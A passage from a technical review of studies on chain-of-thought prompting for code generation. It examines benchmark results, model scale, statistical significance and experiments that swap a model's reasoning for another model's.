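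The gain was larger on harder tasks. GPT-4 rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers reviewed its ratings. Self-planning gained 6 points over direct prompting on the easiest group and 19 on each of the two harder groups. This fits the idea that planning helps most where an early choice is difficult. However, the groups contain only 67, 47 and 43 tasks, and the breakdown by difficulty uses the original tests.

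Layout also affected the scores. Plans written as continuous prose scored 55.8% instead of 60.3%, while plans cut down to a few keywords scored 61.5%, so Codex did not need long plans to benefit from them.

Jiang and colleagues also tried the instruction "Let's think step by step", without examples, and found that its effect depended on whether Codex wrote the reasoning and the code in one call or two. With one call, Codex solved 18.0% of HumanEval, 30 points below direct prompting. With the reasoning in one call and the code in a second, it solved 50.6%, 2.5 points above direct prompting.

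Response lengths suggest a possible cause. One-call responses averaged 79 tokens, against 42 for direct prompting and 382 for the two calls together, so many of them can hardly have contained both useful reasoning and a complete program. Codex was trained to continue text and lacked the instruction-following training given to later chat models, so it may often have failed to move on from the reasoning to the code. Even if the two-call version fixed four tasks and broke none, the p-value would be 0.125, so its net gain of four tasks cannot be statistically significant either.

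The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning makes a model's attempts more alike. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, few-shot chain-of-thought raised pass@1 but lowered pass@10 from 75.0% to 68.6%. In Li and colleagues' tests, it raised both pass@1 and pass@5. The results probably differ because Jiang and colleagues generated one piece of reasoning text per task and drew all ten programs from it, so if that text was wrong, all ten started from the same mistake.

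### Later tests on stronger models

GPT-4o had much less room to improve. In *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked it for a chain of thought, added that to the task description and then asked for the code. Its HumanEval score, averaged over three runs, was 90.4% with direct prompting and 91.5% with the chain of thought, a difference of about two tasks.

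They also tested o1-mini, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. OpenAI did not allow users to ask it for its chain of thought, so they gave it GPT-4o's. Its score went from 93.9% to 94.1%, a difference that was not significant in a paired test. Because the reasoning came from another model, which scored lower on the benchmark, this result shows little about what the plain instruction would do.

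Other methods still raised GPT-4o's score. AgentCoder, which has a model write tests, run the code against them and revise it, reached 96.3%. Without the test results and revisions, its score fell to 87.8%, below direct prompting. Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from the feedback and that the wording of the prompts mattered little.

Their experiment on translating code shows another way a prompt can appear to improve a model's ability. When translating Python to Java, GPT-4o scored 0 out of 1 with a direct prompt and 0.776 with one example in the prompt. GPT-4o could evidently already translate the code, but without an example it tended to wrap the function in a complete class, which the test script could not use. Some of the benefit of examples in the 2023 studies may have the same cause.

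In tests on newer models, the plain instruction has had small effects in both directions. It lowered average pass@1 from 54.10% to 52.03% in the comparison by Jin and colleagues, while the chain-of-thought prompt in *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* raised one model's average by 1.3 points.

### How many prompt effects survive a paired test

We would expect two prompts that work equally well to differ by a point or two. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, show how common such differences are. They wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request), each adding a rule to the one before. They tested these on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, using CoderEval, a benchmark with 230 Java and 230 Python tasks. For each model, they compared the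 four longer prompts with the shortest, using McNemar's test with a correction for multiple comparisons.

There were 96 such comparisons without worked examples, across the two languages and three ways of generating and scoring programs. The score changed in 90 of them, but only 8 changes were significant, and 6 of those were losses. Some of the nonsignificant changes could look convincing without the test. For example, GPT-OSS-20B solved 20.9% of the Python tasks with the shortest prompt, 24.4% with the second and 17.0% with the fifth, but neither difference from the shortest prompt was significant.

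The test did detect larger effects. With three worked examples in the prompt, 59 of 96 Java comparisons were significant, but only 1 of 96 Python comparisons was. Many of the Java gains made up for losses that the examples had caused. A fixed set of examples cut Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's greedy score from 37.4% to 7.0%, and the best system prompt brought it back only to 29.6%.

The fourth system prompt tells the model to "think step by step" before writing code and to keep the reasoning private. With greedy decoding and no examples, it raised the 32B model's Java score from 37.4% to 42.6%, one of the two significant gains. Most of that gain also appeared without the step-by-step rule, since the third prompt, which has all the other rules, scored 41.7%. The reported odds ratio and the scores imply that the fourth prompt fixed 16 tasks and broke 4, a net gain of 12. The third prompt's net gain of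 10 tasks was not significant.

Comparing the fourth prompt with the third comes closest to isolating the step-by-step rule. Cheng and Mastropaolo do not test this difference for significance, but their scores give the following changes in pass@1, in percentage points, without worked examples:

| Model | Java, temperature 0 | Python, temperature 0 | Java, temperature 1 | Python, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
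| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | −0.4 | +0.4 | −4.3 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +0.4 | +0.4 | −2.6 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.4 | −1.3 |

The rule is associated with 14 more solved tasks out of 1,840 at temperature 0 and 13 fewer at temperature 1. It appears to have no effect, but this is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because a Qwen model that obeys the instruction to keep its reasoning private writes no reasoning text and so gets none of the extra sequential computation that the text would provide.

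### What the reviews cover

Pooling many studies should average out this sort of noise. In the largest attempt, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct prompting, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the remaining categories, the average score was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without.

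Those figures are weak evidence about code writing. The review groups code writing with machine translation, dialogue and question writing in a "generation" category, and gives no separate figure for it. Where a paper tried several prompts of one kind, the reviewers used the best one, so the averages also mix zero-shot and few-shot prompts. The reviewers' own experiments covered 14 models and 20 datasets, and none of the datasets is a coding benchmark.

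Execution prediction, by contrast, fits the review's definition of symbolic and algorithmic tasks, which are those that could be solved by running a program. CRUXEval, which asks models to predict a function's output, therefore most resembles the category with the largest gains.

In one experiment, Sprague and colleagues had models write a Python program as a plan for solving a word problem. The model then stated the answer at once, worked through the program step by step, or left the program to a Python interpreter. Most of the benefit of chain-of-thought came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan, and the interpreter usually did better still. They conclude that chain-of-thought mainly helps models carry out a calculation. This supports the expectation of smaller gains in code writing, where the computer does the calculating, but only indirectly, because a plan for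 a school arithmetic problem is far simpler than most programs.

Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025) review work on code in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*. Their survey has 68 entries and covers planning prompts, structured prompts, agents, and methods such as CodeCoT that run the code and revise it. They find that methods that use the structure of code or feedback from running it are often associated with better results, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' results for AgentCoder. Pujar and colleagues also warn that terminology and test procedures vary so much that results are hard to compare.

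*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 Wharton School report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, is often cited in arguments that the instruction is out of date. It tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and included no programming tasks. Models without built-in reasoning generally improved a little on average, but they also missed some questions that they answered correctly without the instruction. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer. The report also found that many recent models reason step by step without being asked, and that the instruction did little for them.

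### Reasoning in the direct condition

That last finding points to a flaw in most of these comparisons. A chat model given only a task description may still explain its approach before writing the code. The "direct" condition then contains reasoning too, so the experiment only measures the effect of adding more.

A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let u be the share of direct responses that contain reasoning before the code, v the share under the chain-of-thought prompt, and δ the average effect of such reasoning on the pass rate. If δ is the same under both prompts and the instruction has no other effect, then

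$$\text{measured gain} = (v-u)\,\delta$$

Suppose reasoning raises the pass rate by 6 points, and the model reasons in 70% of its responses to the direct prompt and 95% of its responses to the chain-of-thought prompt. The measured gain is then 1.5 points, which is two or three tasks on HumanEval. A harmful effect would shrink in the same way. If the model tends to reason unprompted on the tasks where reasoning helps most, the measured gain will be even smaller, because the instruction adds reasoning mostly where it helps less.

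Part of the decline in measured gains since 2023 could therefore come from the baseline, since newer models may already reason when prompted directly. Codex's direct responses averaged 42 tokens, which leaves little room for anything but code. Wang and colleagues' direct prompt for GPT-4o was just the HumanEval description, so the model was free to explain its approach before writing code. A near-zero gain for GPT-4o is good evidence that the chain-of-thought instruction is not worth adding, but much weaker evidence that the model would code equally well if it never reasoned.

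The chain-of-thought condition can also include responses that don't reason before answering. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), researchers added "Let's think step-by-step" to questions that called for a numerical rating. GPT-4 reasoned first only some of the time. In other cases it gave no reasoning, or explained the rating only after giving it, too late to affect the answer. The same can happen with code, since a chat model may put its explanation after the program.

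Sprague and colleagues dealt with the problem by telling models in the direct condition to answer immediately, then checking how early the answer appeared in the output. A coding experiment could similarly ask for code only and count the words before the first line of the program. This would measure how much a model loses when it is not allowed to reason. However, someone deciding whether to add a sentence to a prompt needs to know how the model behaves without that sentence. An experiment could answer both questions by using both the code-only prompt and the unmodified prompt as baselines.

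## The same instruction given to models of different sizes

The belief that chain-of-thought prompting works only for large models comes from experiments on arithmetic. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called the method's success "an emergent ability of model scale". Small models got no benefit or did worse, so nobody could have predicted the large models' gains from the small models' results. Kojima and colleagues found much the same for the prompt "Let's think step by step".

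Jin and colleagues suggest that small models may need written reasoning, while larger ones may have already learned such reasoning during training. The chain-of-thought gain on code should then shrink with scale, contrary to the expectation that it grows.

### The size curves on arithmetic

Wei and colleagues used few-shot prompts, with eight worked examples for most datasets. The baseline examples gave only answers, and the chain-of-thought examples included reasoning. The comparison therefore isolates the reasoning, but its baseline is not direct prompting. These are the results on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, for Google's LaMDA and PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3 models (accuracy in per cent):

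| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
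| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

All seven models below 10 billion parameters lost accuracy. The losses were small, but these models solved fewer than 5% of the problems to begin with, so their accuracy couldn't fall far. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for gains at around 100 billion parameters, which doesn't fit their own table very well. PaLM gained 20 points with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA gained less than 8 with 137 billion. On MAWPS, an easier collection of word problems, even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM gained 4.3 points. Wei and colleagues also warn that scale tends to correlate with other factors, such as training compute.

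The zero-shot results show the same thing more clearly. On MultiArith, the instruction raised the accuracy of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 3.3% to 19.0%. It raised text-davinci-001, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, from 8.0% to 47.8%, and its successor text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7%. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the two later models. If they also have 175 billion parameters, as researchers generally presumed, the gain grew from 16 to 40 to 61 points with no change in scale.

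The gain also depends on whether the prompt includes examples with reasoning. PaLM with 62 billion parameters gained 20.3 points on GSM8K from such examples, but in tests by Kojima and colleagues it gained only 3.5 from the instruction alone. With 540 billion parameters, PaLM gained 30.5 points from the instruction alone. A model may need to be larger, or better trained, to reason usefully without being shown how.

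Wei and colleagues read the models' mistakes to see why size helped. Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and they often repeated themselves or never reached an answer a script could read. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM made subtler mistakes. When asked how many 6-inch pieces come from 4 feet of wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest PaLM first converted 4 feet to 48 inches and answered 8. Of 45 errors by the 62-billion-parameter model, 20 were misunderstandings of this sort and 18 were missing steps. The largest PaLM corrected a substantial share of both.

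Some of the weakness was in arithmetic. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, solved 16.6% of MAWPS problems without reasoning and 19.1% with it. When a calculator redid the sums in its reasoning text, the score rose to 42.7%. When a model writes code, the computer that runs the program does the sums, so a size threshold measured on arithmetic may not apply.

Codex gained much more from reasoning on math problems than on code. Its GSM8K score rose from 19.7% to 63.1%, the largest gain of any model that Wei and colleagues tested. In the structured-prompting study by Li, Li and colleagues, adding reasoning to the examples raised its HumanEval score by less than 1 point. Wei and colleagues expected reasoning to help most on difficult multi-step problems where larger models do little better without it. Code writing usually doesn't meet that last condition, because larger models write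 much better programs when prompted directly.

### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that abilities can seem to appear suddenly because of the metric researchers choose. If an answer counts only when every part is right, steady improvement on the individual parts can look like a sudden jump in the overall score.

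An invented example shows how this could affect the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model that reasons step by step solves it only if it gets every step right. Suppose also that models of every size are right 10% of the time when they answer directly.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all five are right | Gain over direct prompting |
|---|---|---|
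| 60% | 7.8% | −2.2 points |
| 70% | 16.8% | +6.8 |
| 80% | 32.8% | +22.8 |
| 90% | 59.0% | +49.0 |

Accuracy on each step rises by ten points with each row, but the gain goes from slightly negative to very large. A researcher who tested only the first and last of these models would see what looks like a sudden new ability.

Quanta Magazine described in 2024 how the three researchers tested this on addition. When they scored the digits instead of the whole answer, accuracy rose steadily with model size instead of jumping suddenly. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes their alternative metric. On a word-unscrambling task, it reports that a smoother measure, the number of tokens separating the output from the right answer, correlates poorly with getting the answer exactly right. It also objects that this measure does not separate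 easy questions from hard ones.

Other evidence suggests that not every jump comes from the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their training loss, a measure of how well they predict text. On multiple-choice exams, performance began to improve once the loss fell below a certain level, and this threshold remained under two continuous metrics. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models learned addition from different random starting points, and their scores fell into two clusters, again under a continuous metric. Any comparison between one small model and one large one therefore calls for caution, since some of the difference may be luck in training.

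None of these experiments measures the chain-of-thought gain on code, but the objection applies fairly strongly to pass@1, because one wrong line can make a whole program fail. An instruction could improve a small model's programs considerably without raising its pass@1. The large models' gains are still real, because a programmer needs code that works. But a gain of zero for a small model is poor evidence that reasoning had no effect, and a sudden rise between two sizes may not mark a threshold.

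### Predicting what a program does

On code, the clearest sign that stronger models benefit more comes from CRUXEval, whose 800 short functions test execution prediction. Gu and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompts on four models and obtained these pass@1 scores, in per cent:

| Model | Input prediction: direct | With reasoning | Gain | Output prediction: direct | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
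| Code Llama 13B | 39.0 | 39.1 | +0.1 | 38.4 | 39.3 | +0.9 |
| Code Llama 34B | 46.5 | 50.4 | +3.9 | 41.1 | 46.0 | +4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.2 | 49.1 | −0.1 | 50.0 | 63.3 | +13.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.1 | 74.8 | +7.7 | 63.4 | 81.9 | +18.5 |

GPT-4 and Code Llama 34B gained on both tasks, GPT-3.5 gained only on output prediction, and Code Llama 13B gained on neither, since 0.9 points is well within the noise. With chain of thought, GPT-4 predicted the output correctly for 148 more of the 800 functions, far more than chance could produce. Models that did better without chain of thought gained more from it on output prediction. Gu and colleagues think output prediction benefits more because the model only has to execute the program step by step, whereas finding an input takes harder reasoning.

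The four models did not all receive the same kind of prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, with no worked example. Code Llama received a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt containing one solved function with its reasoning. Gu and colleagues used examples because many models otherwise gave answers that were hard for a script to parse. Code Llama's direct prompts also contained solved examples, but without reasoning. Its direct prompt for input prediction includes the words "think step by step", but ends with the marker that opens the answer, so the model has no room to reason first.

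The direct prompts for the GPT models forbade any output beyond the answer. This kept written reasoning out of the baseline, whereas many comparisons on code writing are weakened by a baseline that already includes it. The 18.5 points therefore measure what GPT-4 loses when it is not allowed to write out its reasoning. A user whose prompt neither requested nor forbade reasoning might gain less by requesting it.

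At pass@5, GPT-3.5's gains were much closer to GPT-4's. It gained 21.1 points on output prediction, against 22.0 for GPT-4, and 9.8 points on input prediction, where it had gained nothing at pass@1. Gu and colleagues measured pass@5 at a higher temperature, so the two metrics are not strictly comparable, but it seems that GPT-3.5's reasoning could often reach the right answer, though unreliably. This fits the five-step illustration, in which a modest improvement on each step makes a large difference to the overall result.

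Even GPT-4 made mistakes of this kind. One function returned a particular phrase only for numbers between 0 and 1,000, and GPT-4 placed 6,173 in that range in its reasoning. When Gu and colleagues asked it about the comparison alone, it answered correctly.

Only the two Code Llama models differ mainly in size. Going from 13 to 34 billion parameters raised the gain by 3.8 points on input prediction and 4.0 on output prediction. Gu and colleagues estimate the sampling noise in a single score at about 1.5 points. If a gain has about the same noise, the difference between two gains has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and a 4-point difference falls just short of statistical significance. Comparing scores problem by problem usually reduces the noise, so the difference may turn out to be significant. The increase is similar on both tasks, but they use the same functions, so this is weaker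 evidence than a second experiment would provide.

The GPT models differ from Code Llama in more than size. The Code Llama models were base models, trained to continue text, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained further as chat assistants. OpenAI also hasn't published their sizes. CRUXEval therefore gives good evidence that the gain on output prediction rises with capability, but only suggestive evidence that it rises with scale.

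### Writing Python programs

Jin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on code writing, giving both prompts to six models. The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 and 32 billion parameters, its Qwen3-Coder with 30 and 480 billion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. The six Python benchmarks were HumanEval, MBPP, MHPP, BigCodeBench, OpenEval and CodeHarmony. OpenEval has 178 tasks that emphasise multi-step planning, and CodeHarmony has 153 test tasks that language models generated from open-source code.

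An error in Jin and colleagues' published averages affects the question of scale. Their table swaps the averages for direct prompting and zero-shot chain-of-thought for two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-3.5. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it gives 44.65% for direct prompting and 43.59% for zero-shot chain-of-thought, but the six benchmark scores average 43.59% and 44.65% respectively. Jin and colleagues write that the instruction underperforms across all six models, but their benchmark scores show slight gains for these two. With the swaps corrected, the average over all models falls from 53.8% to 52.0%, a loss of 1.8 points instead of the reported 2.1.

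These are the gains on each benchmark, in percentage points, calculated from the individual scores. The task counts are those that the scores imply:

| Benchmark (tasks) | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 480B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (148) | −3.4 | +1.4 | −17.6 | −17.6 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| CodeHarmony (153) | −2.6 | −0.7 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −5.9 |
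| HumanEval (164) | +0.6 | −1.2 | −6.1 | −7.9 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| MBPP (500) | −6.6 | −0.6 | +4.6 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| MHPP (210) | +13.3 | −1.4 | −6.2 | −5.2 | +1.9 | +4.3 |
| OpenEval (178) | +5.1 | −7.9 | −2.8 | −1.7 | +1.7 | −2.8 |
| Average of the six | +1.1 | −1.7 | −4.6 | −5.7 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Net change in tasks solved | −4 | −21 | −30 | −61 | +2 | −13 |

The paper describes BigCodeBench as having about 1,140 tasks, but every score on it corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 148, the size of that benchmark's "Hard" subset. The MBPP scores likewise fit the 500-task test set and not the full set of 974.

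Read along the row of averages, the table seems to support the idea that larger models benefit less. The gain falls from the smaller to the larger model in all three pairs. However, three pairs would all move in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance alone, and the individual falls are small. A rough calculation shows how small. If a share *d* of the tasks on a benchmark changes result between the two prompts, the standard error of the gain on *n* tasks is about

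$$SE_{\text{gain}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If we guess that *d* is 15% on every benchmark, the average gain over the six has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The difference between two models' average gains would then have to be at least about 3.2 points to be significant. The actual differences are 2.8, 1.2 and 1.4 points.

Single benchmarks also strongly affect the averages. Without MHPP, the average change is −1.4 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and −1.8 for the 32B model, so nearly all of the difference between them disappears. The 7B model's positive average also depends on weighting every benchmark equally. Across all benchmarks, it solved four fewer tasks in total with the instruction than without it.

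The Qwen3-Coder losses are too large to be noise. On BigCodeBench, each model solved 47 tasks without the instruction and 21 with it. Even if none of those 21 were among the original 47, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.002. Jin and colleagues suggest that these models reason poorly without guidance because they use only some of their parameters for each token. But it is odd that models with 480 billion and 30 billion parameters have exactly the same scores before and after. They also tie on HumanEval with the instruction, at 141 of 164 tasks. A shared fault in how the script extracted the programs could produce this pattern, and so could responses being cut off at the length limit. Without BigCodeBench, the average losses shrink to 2.0 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger.

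### The same models in twelve languages

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on HumanEval-XL, which extends HumanEval to other programming languages. The scores fit 80 tasks in each of 12 languages, although the paper states 164. Averaged over the languages, pass@1 was as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Direct | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Gain | Average gain on the six Python benchmarks |
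|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.17 | 61.98 | −2.2 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 71.35 | 71.15 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 74.69 | 76.04 | +1.4 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 77.40 | 79.58 | +2.2 | −5.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.21 | 56.46 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85.52 | 86.15 | +0.6 | −0.7 |

Unlike on the Python benchmarks, the larger model in both Qwen pairs gains more from the instruction than the smaller one. The GPT pair is the only one in which the larger model still gains less. The instruction's effect also changes sign for four of the six models. The two Qwen3-Coder models, which lost the most on the Python benchmarks, gained the most here, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their architecture makes their own reasoning harmful.

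The instruction's effect varies more between individual languages than the averages show. With the instruction, the 480B model solved 10 more of the 80 C# tasks, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 14 fewer of the PHP tasks. The 960 tasks are also not independent observations, because they are versions of the same problems in 12 languages. If the instruction leads a model to misunderstand one problem, the same mistake may recur in all 12.

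Across all six models, the average gain is 0.5 points according to the paper's tables but 1.17 according to its text. Jin and colleagues also write that the instruction does the most harm in statically typed languages, such as Java and C#, where each variable's type is fixed before the program runs. Their tables show the reverse for the plain instruction, with an average gain of 1.0 point in statically typed languages and an average loss of 0.2 points in the others. Both averages are close to zero, so it is safer to conclude that typing makes no clear difference.

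Programming language cannot fully explain why the two sets of results disagree, because they disagree on Python too. With the instruction, the 480B model solved 13 fewer tasks on HumanEval but 3 more on the Python part of HumanEval-XL. When prompted directly, GPT-5 failed 7 of HumanEval's 164 tasks but 20 of the 80 Python tasks in HumanEval-XL. Even if those 80 included all 7 tasks it failed on HumanEval, that would explain only 7 of the 20 failures, so the prompts, the tests or the scoring must differ as well. Differences in procedure therefore seem to matter at least as much as model size.

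### Difficulty and hidden ceilings

The most striking gain in the Python table is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's on MHPP, a benchmark that Dai, Lu and colleagues wrote to be harder than HumanEval. The instruction raised the model's pass rate from 8.57% to 21.90%, or from 18 tasks to 46. This gain is statistically significant whatever mix of newly solved and newly failed tasks produced it. On MBPP's 500 much simpler tasks, the same model solved 33 fewer with the instruction, a loss that is also significant unless more than half of the tasks changed result. So for this model the instruction helped on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones, as we would expect if writing a plan only helps when the program is difficult.

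The other results do not support this. Across the remaining five models, the instruction lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points on MHPP, the harder benchmark, and 0.3 points on MBPP. The 7B model's score also fell on BigCodeBench, where it solved fewer than one in five tasks. Jin and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps most on complex benchmarks, but the large gains behind that conclusion come mainly from the methods in which a stronger model writes the reasoning.

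Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's baseline of 8.57% on MHPP is suspiciously low. With direct prompting, the model beat GPT-3.5 by 10 points on HumanEval, yet it solved only 18 MHPP tasks to GPT-3.5's 50. Either MHPP tests for a weakness that HumanEval misses, or something about the direct prompt caused the 7B model to fail tasks it could have solved. In the second case, part of the gain would reflect an artificially low baseline. The scores fit both explanations, but reading the model's programs would show which is right.

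The largest models are harder to compare because the benchmarks may leave them little room to improve. On HumanEval, GPT-5 had only 7 tasks left to solve. On the other benchmarks, many of the unsolved tasks are probably out of reach for reasons that have little to do with programming skill, such as descriptions that don't match their tests. GPT-5 solved just 58% of MBPP, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a far weaker model, solved 57.2%. No model exceeded 62.4% on MBPP under any prompt in the study. On OpenEval, GPT-5 solved 51%, and the highest score was 51.7%. The best score on CodeHarmony, 70.6%, came from GPT-3.5 with direct prompting.

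A strong model that passes 58% of MBPP may therefore be able to gain only 4 or 5 points, not 42, though it could still lose all 58. This can bias a comparison of sizes. Suppose 62% of the tasks are solvable, and the instruction fixes half of the solvable tasks a model fails and breaks a twentieth of those it already solves. A model that solves 58% would gain 2 points and lose 2.9, a net loss of 0.9. A weaker model that solves 30% would gain 16 points and lose 1.5, a net gain of 14.5 that would come entirely from having more left to fix. Memorised tasks could have a similar effect, because a model would pass them directly and reasoning could only make it fail some of them.

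### Pairs that differ in more than size

Jin and colleagues present their three pairs as differing only in the number of parameters. That is roughly true of Qwen2.5-Coder but not of GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to reason before it answers. Unless the experimenter turns this reasoning down, even a "direct" response follows reasoning that the user does not see, so the experiment compares two conditions that both include reasoning. GPT-5's average change of −0.7 points is therefore little evidence of whether a model of its size benefits from reasoning. It is mainly evidence that adding "Let's think step by step" is redundant.

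The size of the two Qwen3-Coder models can be measured by total parameters or by parameters used per token, since the smaller model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token and the larger 35 billion. The four Qwen models' average gains on the Python benchmarks are +1.1, −4.6, −1.7 and −5.7 points in order of total parameters, and −4.6, +1.1, −1.7 and −5.7 in order of parameters used per token. Neither order shows a steady trend, and the Qwen3 models also come from a later generation, with different training.

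In the two remaining pairs, size is close to being the only difference. From Code Llama 13B to 34B, the gain on execution prediction rose by about 4 points, which gives some support to the idea that larger models benefit more from tracing a program in writing. From Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to 32B, the gain on code writing fell by 2.8 points on the Python benchmarks but rose by 2.0 across the 12 languages, so this pair shows no consistent effect of size. Neither pair could reveal a threshold or a peak at an intermediate size, because each includes only two sizes.

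Settling the matter would take a considerably larger study. With one run per task and 15% of tasks changing result, a 2-point difference in gain between two models would need about 2,900 tasks to be significant, and about 5,900 for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. All six Python benchmarks together have 1,353. Running each task many times would reduce the number required. Testing four or five sizes from one family with the same training data would also help. So would reporting fixes and breaks separately, because a larger model could gain less if it has fewer failures to fix or if its reasoning breaks more programs that would have worked.

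## Experiments that change or replace the reasoning text

A model that reasons before it codes has to write a plan and then turn it into a program. Prompt comparisons measure the two steps together. When a small model gains nothing from "Let's think step by step", it may have written bad plans or failed to use good ones. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by replacing the reasoning text and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

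One way to replace a model's reasoning is to have another model write it. In the simple formula for gains and losses, this changes q, the chance that the plan is sound, but should leave a and b, the coding model's pass rates after sound and unsound plans, roughly the same. A correct plan from an expert brings q close to 1, so the resulting pass rate is an estimate of a. Text with deliberate mistakes gives an estimate of b. Researchers have also replaced reasoning with rows of dots, which should work as well as words if reasoning helps only by giving the model more computation. If the content of the reasoning matters, good text should raise pass rates and bad text should lower them.

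### Small models with better plans

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought in Neural Code Generation*, tested ten code models with 220 million to 7 billion parameters. They showed each model a few worked examples and asked it to write reasoning for HumanEval's tasks. To measure the quality of the reasoning, they had GPT-3.5 judge whether each response described the same behaviour as a correct program. They call the share that passed this check "consistency".

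Eight of the ten models scored below 40% on consistency, while GPT-4 scored 97%. Model size explains only part of this difference. StarCoder's consistency rose steadily with size, but CodeGen scored higher with 2 billion parameters than with 6 billion, and the largest CodeT5+ model scored only 7%.

The researchers then measured pass@1 on HumanEval with direct prompting, with the model's own step-by-step reasoning and with reasoning by GPT-3.5. All figures are in per cent:

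| Model | Consistency of own reasoning | Direct | Own reasoning ("think step by step") | GPT-3.5's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ 220M | 0.6 | 12.2 | 14.0 | 23.2 |
| CodeGen 350M | 0.6 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 24.4 |
| CodeT5+ 770M | 0.6 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 31.7 |
| StarCoder 1B | 31.7 | 12.8 | 15.9 | 28.7 |
| CodeGen 2B | 39.0 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 41.5 |
| CodeT5+ 2B | 27.4 | 23.8 | 27.4 | 38.4 |
| StarCoder 3B | 61.0 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 39.6 |
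| CodeGen 6B | 28.7 | 27.4 | 29.9 | 43.3 |
| CodeT5+ 6B | 7.3 | 26.2 | 33.5 | 47.6 |
| StarCoder 7B | 78.7 | 22.0 | 28.1 | 41.5 |
| Average | 27.6 | 19.9 | 22.7 | 36.0 |

Every model did much better with GPT-3.5's reasoning than with its own. Even CodeGen 350M, which almost never wrote acceptable reasoning, solved 16 more tasks with GPT-3.5's reasoning than with direct prompting. Larger models used this reasoning somewhat better. The two smallest gained 10 to 11 points, while the three largest gained 16 to 21.

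The paper's definition of the scores with reasoning would inflate these gains, because a model receives reasoning only for tasks it has already failed, so its score can never fall. Yet three HumanEval scores for other prompts that rely on the model's own reasoning do fall, so the published scores can't all follow this definition. If the scoring did favour reasoning, it favoured both the model's own reasoning and borrowed reasoning, so the difference between the two is more trustworthy than either gain over direct prompting.

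Yang and colleagues also compared several models for generating the reasoning. They made their own, COTTON, by training CodeLlama 7B for about six hours on 9,000 pieces of reasoning generated by GPT-3.5.

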